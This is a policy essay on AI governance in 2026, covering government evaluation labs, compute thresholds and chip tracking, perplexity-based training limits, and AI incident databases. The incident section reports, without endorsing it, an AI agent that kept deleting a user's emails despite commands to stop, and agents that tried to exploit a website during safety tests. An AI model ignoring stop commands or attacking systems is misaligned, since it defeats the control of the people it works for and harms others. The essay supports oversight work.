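The American government has divided the work among several bodies. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) unveiled a testing platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). Only NIST holds the data, so developers cannot train their models on the questions in advance.

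A separate centre at NIST assesses the safety of new models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. A director hired in April 2026 lasted only days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has filled in since then.

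The centre relies heavily on partners. It has worked with the company Scale AI since 2025 under an agreement that allows joint research. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes their first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67%. If scores rise as fast as they did on *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model will pass 90% in about eight months. DualChem also tests whether models refuse dangerous questions, however, and may remain useful for that even after models can answer all the chemistry correctly. Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

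In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. The Associated Press has since reported that the centre stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress began asking why. There is good evidence that the centre's own public reports stopped, but the claim that the administration ordered this rests only on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

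Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In late July AISI published a joint assessment with the centre, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading American closed models in hacking ability. Scale published DualChem in October. But a partner can only publish what both sides agree to release, so these publications are a poor substitute for regular reports.

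### The secret cyber tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs a small group of national security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a group meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure.

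The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, and there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework that carries out this order, but did not disclose the text. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework covers only cybersecurity. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld key documents from the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

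There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Models can learn the answers to a widely available test without gaining the skill it is meant to measure, which is why Scale has held back DualChem's data. A detailed hacking test could also help criminals. These reasons do not apply to the framework's start date, rules for appeals or criteria for trusted partners, since publishing them would not help a model learn the answers.

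Secrecy also hides errors. Fithian and ErnestScribbler found weaknesses in METR's measurements because they had its data, and METR's reputation has survived. If the classified tests treat a three-minute task and a 30-minute task as very different in difficulty, outsiders could not point this out. A misplaced threshold could delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

The federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The check would take extra time. The centres also rely on government contracts, so they would probably be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

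Commercial secrets call for a different compromise, in which the evaluator publishes its conclusions without some of the evidence. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers know what they cannot check. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an independent opinion on it would have been especially useful.

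Tests go out of date quickly, which makes it easier to limit secrecy. If a test will be useless in a year, an agency can publish most of it then and let outsiders find the errors in time to improve the next one. It would have to withhold questions that remain dangerous, such as those that reveal unpatched security flaws or how to make a chemical weapon.

### What to build first

Because an evaluation facility has separable parts, an agency can decide whether to build now, run a pilot or wait for each one.

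The case for acting now is clearest for hiring staff and negotiating access agreements, because an agency learns little about testing models by waiting. Free software already exists, so the agency should adopt it and keep its records in a format that other programs can read.

The agency should also build a modest secure computing system from general-purpose machines that it can move to other work. Flexible safeguards are probably worth the extra money, since AISI had to change its safeguards quickly. Specialised premises for classified or biological work are expensive and have few other uses, so if a legislature is about to decide whether the agency will do such work, the agency should wait for the decision before committing to them.

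Test tasks are well suited to a series of pilots. Suppose a laboratory needs to spend $1 million on new tasks each year, and next year's set, if experts write it now, has a 40% chance of being made useless by changes in AI. Buying both sets today would waste $400,000 on average. Buying one set at a time avoids this loss, as long as the laboratory starts each set early enough to have it ready.

This supports the common advice to pay for staff, access and secure computing first and fixed test suites last, but only as advice about where to put the long-term money. It is a poor guide to the order in which to do the work. AISI, for example, discovered the weaknesses in its safeguards during a real evaluation. A laboratory that spent two years recruiting and building before it tested anything would have little experience of running evaluations. Developers may also be reluctant to give access to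 a body that has no useful tests to run.

Staff and access also do not always last as long as the advice assumes. The American centre has lost staff and two directors, and developers take part voluntarily. A good set of test records could outlast both the staff and the access. An agency should therefore begin with a few people, borrowed or free software, one access agreement and a small set of temporary tasks. It can then spend most of its permanent budget on staff and secure computing, and a smaller sum each year on new tests.

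### The case for keeping old tests

Frequent changes to evaluation tasks make it difficult to see how fast AI is improving. In January 2026 Cotra's middle forecast was that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March that seemed much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours looks close to the forecast, but it came from new and harder tasks. Without a common set of tasks, nobody can say how accurate the forecast was.

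A short series of results can also hide a change in the trend. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found no acceleration on one test, although it did on others. Epoch AI had only about a year of results on that test from before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived, so it had little statistical power to detect a change. An agency that replaced all its tests every year would always have this problem.

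Old tests also remain useful for weaker models. AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download and run, were as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A test that has become too easy for the best closed models could therefore still measure open ones for about half a year. This matters because a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

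But a long series of test scores does not guarantee a meaningful measure of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, argues that test scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. A rise from 20% to 30% may represent a larger or smaller gain in ability than a rise from 70% to 80%. Keeping the test the same for ten years would not fix this. A fixed limit on compute can also make a stable test misleading, since newer models may benefit more from extra time on a problem.

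A laboratory can get much of the benefit of stability by keeping a small private set of tasks unchanged for several years. It could run every important model on them twice, once with the original compute limit and once with a higher one. When it introduces new tasks, it should also run older models on them before developers withdraw those models. This is worth the expense. Fithian could use METR's published data to compare 26 systems from different years only because it included results for them on a shared collection of tasks.

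## Compute monitoring

An evaluation laboratory can test only the models it knows about. Compute monitoring helps an agency find the others, or at least the companies and data centres that could produce them. Some monitoring relies on paperwork that a regulator can redesign in a few weeks, but some proposals would build functions into the chips, where they would be hard to change after manufacture.

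### Why governments watch chips

People can copy algorithms and data in secret, but chips are physical objects that come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips used to train AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A few cloud companies own many of the data centres that house the chips.

A large training run needs thousands of AI chips at once. Nvidia's widely used H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, one chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for three months. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. Few organisations can train at this scale, and a regulator could list most of them.

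Chips have many uses besides training the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so an agency that monitored only those three companies would miss most of it. A training run is also harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear test, which monitoring stations can record without the tester's cooperation. From outside, a data centre training a model looks much like one running a model for customers.

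### Four forms of monitoring

The simplest form of compute monitoring is to require developers to report how many operations they used to train a model. A government can introduce or abolish this requirement quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report plans for training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Even this form needs a technical standard, because the work in an operation depends on the precision of the numbers, and chips calculate faster with less precise ones. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of four.

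Cloud providers' customer records show who rented chips, how many and for how long, but usually not what the customer did with them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. It had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the department had new rules on remote access to chips that particularly affect businesses in Malaysia and Singapore.

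A register of chips and data centres records who owns the equipment and where it is. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. About 400 H100s would need that much power, so a compute register could start from those reports. It would need regular updates, because owners resell chips and build larger sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

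The fourth form relies on functions built into the chip, which might report its location or record its activity. These could give an agency evidence that does not depend on the owner's honesty, but they are the hardest to change.

The lifespans below are rough estimates.

| Form | What it shows | How long it lasts | What changing it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Operations used to train each model | Until the next model | A new form and counting rules |
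| Cloud customer records | Who rented chips, how many and when | Several years, if the law requires providers to keep them | New questions for customers; old answers stay incomplete |
| Registers | Who owns chips and where they are | About five years for a chip, longer for a building | New inspections and a converted database |
| Functions in chips | Location or use, depending on the design | The life of the chip | New firmware if the design allows it, otherwise new chips |

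### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests that it poses them. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

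California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold, although the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year from 2027.

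The European threshold is easier to correct than California's, because the Commission can classify one unusual model individually without changing the rule for every model. Under California's law, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a "frontier model", even if it is dangerous.

The threshold also matters only as much as the duties attached to it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's AI safety law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy by letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, California announced its next steps towards mandatory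 safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so its threshold may soon carry heavier duties.

### How a threshold ages

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train a model with the same abilities. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years it needs

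`C(t) = C₀ / g^t`

and it falls below a threshold T after

`t = ln(C₀/T) / ln(g)`

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, is about six. It puts many AI tests on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same test. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and the requirement will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

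| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 | 12 months |

Ho and colleagues describe their estimate as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, so the first row may be closer to the truth. Even then, the threshold goes out of date much faster than most laws. Progress would have to slow dramatically before a legislature could leave the figure unchanged. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) suggested that efficiency doubling only every five years would be a clear sign of a slowdown. At that pace, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take almost 17 years.

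The 2020 paper also found that gains from algorithms and hardware multiply. If the same budget buys 1.5 times as much compute next year and algorithms are six times as efficient, the developer can do nine times as much useful training.

A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up. A threshold of 10^26, divided by six every year, would fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. But at today's rental price, a run of that size would cost about $640,000, which thousands of companies and some university departments could afford. The regulator would then have to supervise all of them or accept that it could no longer track everyone with that capability.

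A regulator might instead want to watch only the most advanced models, whatever they can do. The threshold should then follow the compute used in the largest training runs, and might have to rise. A law needs to specify which purpose its threshold serves, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the figure is out of date.

### The Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence of this problem in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. It attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, which California's law also counts.

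Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall below California's threshold. If Anthropic has trained even one model above it, the state's rules for developers still apply to the company, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not cover the smaller ones. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and probably still covers many of them. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train today could have an equivalent below the EU threshold in 11 months.

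Kaplan's figures are consistent with a fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but they cannot confirm how fast it is falling. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. A capability that needed 10^26 operations then would need about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026 if efficiency had grown sixfold a year, or 2.8 × 10^25 if it had grown threefold. Kaplan's statement shows only that most of the models were well below 10^26, which fits either rate.

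Kaplan also says public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, which could mean that efficiency is rising even faster than outsiders think. If outsiders estimated last year's models correctly but put this year's at twice their true compute, a measured sixfold gain in efficiency would really be twelvefold. The measured rate would still be correct if they overestimated every year's models by the same factor.

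These errors also show the value of developers' reports. In the thread, commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to exceed California's threshold. After reading Kaplan's figures, Nesov halved the hardware estimate. An agency that relied on outsiders' guesses would have listed models that the law did not cover.

backslashN thinks the figures are very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs much less compute than its designers thought, more clusters are large enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause could not last as long.

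Nesov was less sure, because the result depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If a model like Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it. These figures are guesses, but the disagreement matters because an efficiency gain that takes an ordinary model below a threshold may leave the most capable models above it for another year.

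Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need chips to test new algorithms as well as to train finished models, so a company's total compute could remain informative even as individual training runs shrink. This favours registers, which show that total, over rules based only on the final training run.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity instead of by how much compute the models used. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what text comes next.

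A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then

`loss = average of −ln(p)`

`perplexity = e^loss`

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when a model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Better models have lower loss. With natural logarithms, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, the same as a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-half.

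Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The safeguards required at each limit would be agreed in advance.

The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that it accounts for better algorithms. A developer that needs only a sixth of the compute to reach the same perplexity still reaches the limit. The developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop before reaching the limit.

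Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models get a lower average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 840. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,400, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.60. The second seems far more advanced, although the models differ only in how they split the text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the developers would also have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of their training data.

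Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but objected to basing a limit on them. The usual score measures a model after pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning afterwards can make the model much more capable without improving the score. Kaplan added that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

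This last objection is particularly serious for a regulator, because a limit on perplexity could lead developers to shift progress into the part of training that perplexity does not measure, just as a compute threshold rewards them for staying below it. Measuring perplexity also requires access to the model, whereas an agency can learn something about compute from sales records and buildings. Perplexity would therefore be more useful as an extra line in developers' reports than as a replacement for other monitoring. A regulator could then compare it with test results for a few years before attaching legal duties to it.

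### Checking where chips are

Location checks have the narrower purpose of finding chips moved to countries where American law forbids their export. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software if they operate outside the United States. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. That is modest, since xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis alone had about 200,000 chips in 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

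The software uses data from the server and the time a message takes to travel between the chip and another computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip replies within a millisecond, the round trip means it must be within about 100 kilometres of the computer that sent the message. Network delays can make a nearby chip seem further away, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is distant.

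Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to distinguish the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru from Singapore, and it cannot identify a building. The checks also do not show who is using the chip over the internet, so an agency would still need cloud customer records.

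Congress is considering whether to make checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, but its chances look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. At a Senate hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

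In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has a reason to play down the difficulties, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports the view that rough location checks are feasible. The announcement does not prove that the checks will work reliably on millions of chips whose owners may not want to cooperate.

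Besides location signals, the most difficult method, the draft bill would accept inspections of data centres or written statements from companies. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 1% of the 100,000 chips registered at a site were missing, checking 300 serial numbers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Written statements are cheaper but add little to what the company has already told the regulator.

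### Recording or limiting what chips do

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* makes a more ambitious proposal, that chips occasionally save a record of the AI model they are training. The developer would keep a log of its training runs and later show inspectors that the log accounted for the records saved on a sample of chips. Inspectors could then check the developer's claims about training compute.

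Under another proposal, a chip would need a renewable licence to keep running at full speed, and a regulator could refuse to renew it if the owner broke the rules. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, discusses such functions and notes that many advanced chips already have some of the necessary security features, such as a secret key that proves a chip's identity.

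These proposals are less ready than location checks. Shavit's method needs a reliable way to compare a chip's records with a complicated training run, and a system that must resist a determined government needs much stronger protection than one that discourages ordinary smugglers. The circuits may cost little, but designing, testing and inspecting them would take years and specialist staff.

The proposals raise different privacy objections. A location check can reveal where a company keeps its equipment, which might interest competitors and thieves. Records of a training run could expose trade secrets. Shavit's design reduces this risk by storing a short digital fingerprint of the model instead of the model itself, but inspectors would still need some information about how the developer trained it.

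The security objection applies most strongly to licences. A function that lets a government switch off a smuggled chip could also let a hacker switch off a hospital's computers. Foreign customers may also refuse to buy chips that the American government can disable. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any, and argued that building in a secret control would make everyone less safe. A function that only reports a chip's location carries less risk, because a hacker who takes control of it cannot switch off the chip.

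The American government tried to build access for itself into hardware in 1993, when the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities decode them. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users block this access. Few people wanted the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it. Publishing the design for outside testing before manufacture might have exposed the flaw sooner.

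### Fitting a function before knowing whether it is the right one

Waiting to introduce compute monitoring has an unusual drawback, because a chip sold without the necessary hardware may never gain it and can remain in use for five years or more. When deciding whether to wait, policymakers have to weigh the risk of irreversible harm against the risk of spending money they cannot recover.

A delay in adding a new function to chips matters less when sales are growing quickly. Suppose chips last five years and manufacturers have been fitting the function for two. If sales are constant, 60% of the chips in use will still lack it. If the computing capacity sold doubles every year, the older chips will provide only about 23% of the computing capacity in use.

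Older chips become a smaller part of total computing power, but better algorithms let each of them contribute more to a dangerous model. After two years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, the 32,000 H100s that can train a model with 10^26 operations in three months will be able to do 36 times as much useful training in the same time.

Acting early could lead manufacturers to build the wrong function into their chips. A chip designed to recognise a single very large training run might be of little use if developers switch to many smaller ones. The Chip Security Act could also encourage companies to perfect checks on where chips are, when regulators will later need to know what they are used for.

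An invented example suggests that a small security risk in a chip's monitoring function can easily cost more than the circuit itself. Suppose the function adds $40 to the cost of a $30,000 chip that lasts five years, and that the function has an even chance of proving useless. On average it provides two and a half years of useful monitoring, so it is worthwhile if monitoring one chip for a year is worth more than $16. If the function also has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that costs the owner $5,000, the expected cost rises by $50 and the break-even value rises to $36.

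Updatable firmware, the software that controls a device's hardware, reduces the risk of choosing the wrong function. Manufacturers could fit general-purpose security features now and let regulators decide later what the firmware should report. Nvidia's earlier hardware choices, for example, affected which chips could use its location software. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software, then in an early version, would come first to Blackwell chips, which have more of these security features than Nvidia's older models.

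However, whoever can update the firmware can also abuse it. The hardware could permanently limit what an update may do, such as allowing it to report a location but never to stop the chip. Requiring approval from both the manufacturer and the owner would add protection, although an owner who is breaking the rules would have a reason to refuse. Each safeguard removes some of the flexibility that made firmware attractive, but this is probably worthwhile because customers are unlikely to accept a system that a future government could turn into a kill switch.

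A legislature could put the purpose and the most serious duties in the law, and let a regulator change the compute threshold, set in number of operations, after publishing its evidence. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold reviewed annually can be wrong by a factor of six before the next review. The regulator could review it more often, or start a review whenever a model below the threshold matched the test results of one above it. That trigger would need an evaluation facility to supply the results, but it would not depend on forecasts of algorithmic progress.

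An agency can start monitoring without waiting for chip functions. Developers' reports and a basic register use existing knowledge and cost little to revise, so there is a strong case for introducing them now. Location software is ready for a pilot on chips that already support it, with inspections to check how often it is wrong. Governments could pay for prototypes that record training runs and for independent attempts to break them, and could ask manufacturers to include the general security features that several designs would need. Governments should not make operating licences compulsory until researchers have shown that the licences can be secure, because a mistake could disable chips that ordinary businesses and public services rely on.

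## Incident databases

Tests and compute records cannot show everything that goes wrong once people use an AI system, so governments also need incident reports. Setting up a database for them is easy, but deciding what information to request on the reporting form is harder.

### From an event to a warning

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, and carried on despite commands to stop. This is Incident 1542 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection run by a non-profit.

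An incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and submits a report. The first two steps are easy when an agent is deleting its user's emails, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool may never learn that the tool was at fault. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors check that it involves an AI system and describes harm or near harm.

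The editors also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, and a database could count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family.

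Next, staff classify the report so that analysts can compare it with others. If the analysts find a pattern, they can warn people able to prevent a repeat. After Incident 1542, for example, they might tell other makers of email agents to test their stop commands. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists this incident among those the AIID added between May and July. The event had happened more than two months earlier, which is too long a delay for an urgent warning, though not for research.

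### What a schema does

A schema defines the fields that each report must fill in and the categories allowed in them. The date is a field, for example, and "physical injury" might be a category in a field for harm. Categories make it possible to count similar events, but reports leave out any details that the schema has no field for.

A longer form keeps more information but discourages people from completing it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common framework as a compromise. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including the AIID and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29, of which only seven are mandatory. It urged countries to agree on a framework before setting up their own systems, because aligning those systems afterwards would be costly.

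Changing the categories later can create a false trend. If an agency divides "malfunction" into several narrower categories, reports filed under that label fall even if AI is no more reliable, and each new category seems to rise from zero.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) show in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* how much an early list can leave out. They began with 23 types of response to AI risk that other researchers had taken from published frameworks. After examining news reports of incidents, they added nine more, including court action and denial of responsibility. Some of the nine overlap with the older types, but together they received between 37% and 42% of the labels in each of three databases. The team could apply the new list to old incidents because the databases had kept the original articles or links to them.

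### What existing systems collect

The AIID's numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, although this is not an exact count of its incidents. The newest entry concerned AI agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI during safety tests run by another company. Epoch AI published its own account but did not name the models, because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. Incident records may therefore lack important information even when the victim cooperates.

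The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 events at the start of December, more than ten times as many as the AIID. It finds them automatically in the news and uses AI to label them. It also includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. Six of nine entries dated 2 December were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often AI goes wrong.

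The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning about an incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

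Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include catastrophes, theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Theft or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that merely deleted emails would not qualify. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, but Fisher Phillips reports a 24-hour limit for the most urgent cases. The public can also submit reports.

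California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The public cannot obtain the individual reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The White House's refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government's refers to "AI incidents". Neither statement defines an incident. The channel was still under development on 12 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)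 reported that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. Officials can use a hotline to send warnings quickly, but there will be no lasting record of incidents unless they also agree to keep one.

| System | Where reports come from | Who can read them | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly using news stories | Everyone | Harm that nobody has made public |
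| OECD monitor | Automated news searches | Everyone | The same, plus technical details |
| EU, high-risk systems | Companies that provide them | National authorities | Near misses |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | The Commission and national authorities | Faults the developer never hears about |
| California | Developers and the public | State officials and those they choose to tell | Near misses, and most harm from smaller models |
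| US–China channel | The two governments | The two governments | Anything either side prefers to hide |

### Whether people classify incidents consistently

Two people can read the same report and choose different categories. Researchers often measure their agreement with kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

If two reviewers agree on 80% of reports and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

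Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them. They used kappa for whether to flag a plausible worst case, and alpha, a similar measure, for harm and cause. They called their findings about causes provisional because the alpha for cause fell short of the 0.8 that researchers conventionally want before drawing firm conclusions.

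The lowest scores come from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated ten incidents. The highest come from *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), in which engineers sorted faults in a working AI service into four types of cause. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people labelled five security incidents. Their score is the number of labels two people both used divided by the number that either used, and it isn't corrected for chance agreement.

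| Study | Reports compared | What reviewers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Harm / cause / worst-case flag | 0.73 / 0.67 / 0.58 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 300 | Responses to the incident | 0.76 |
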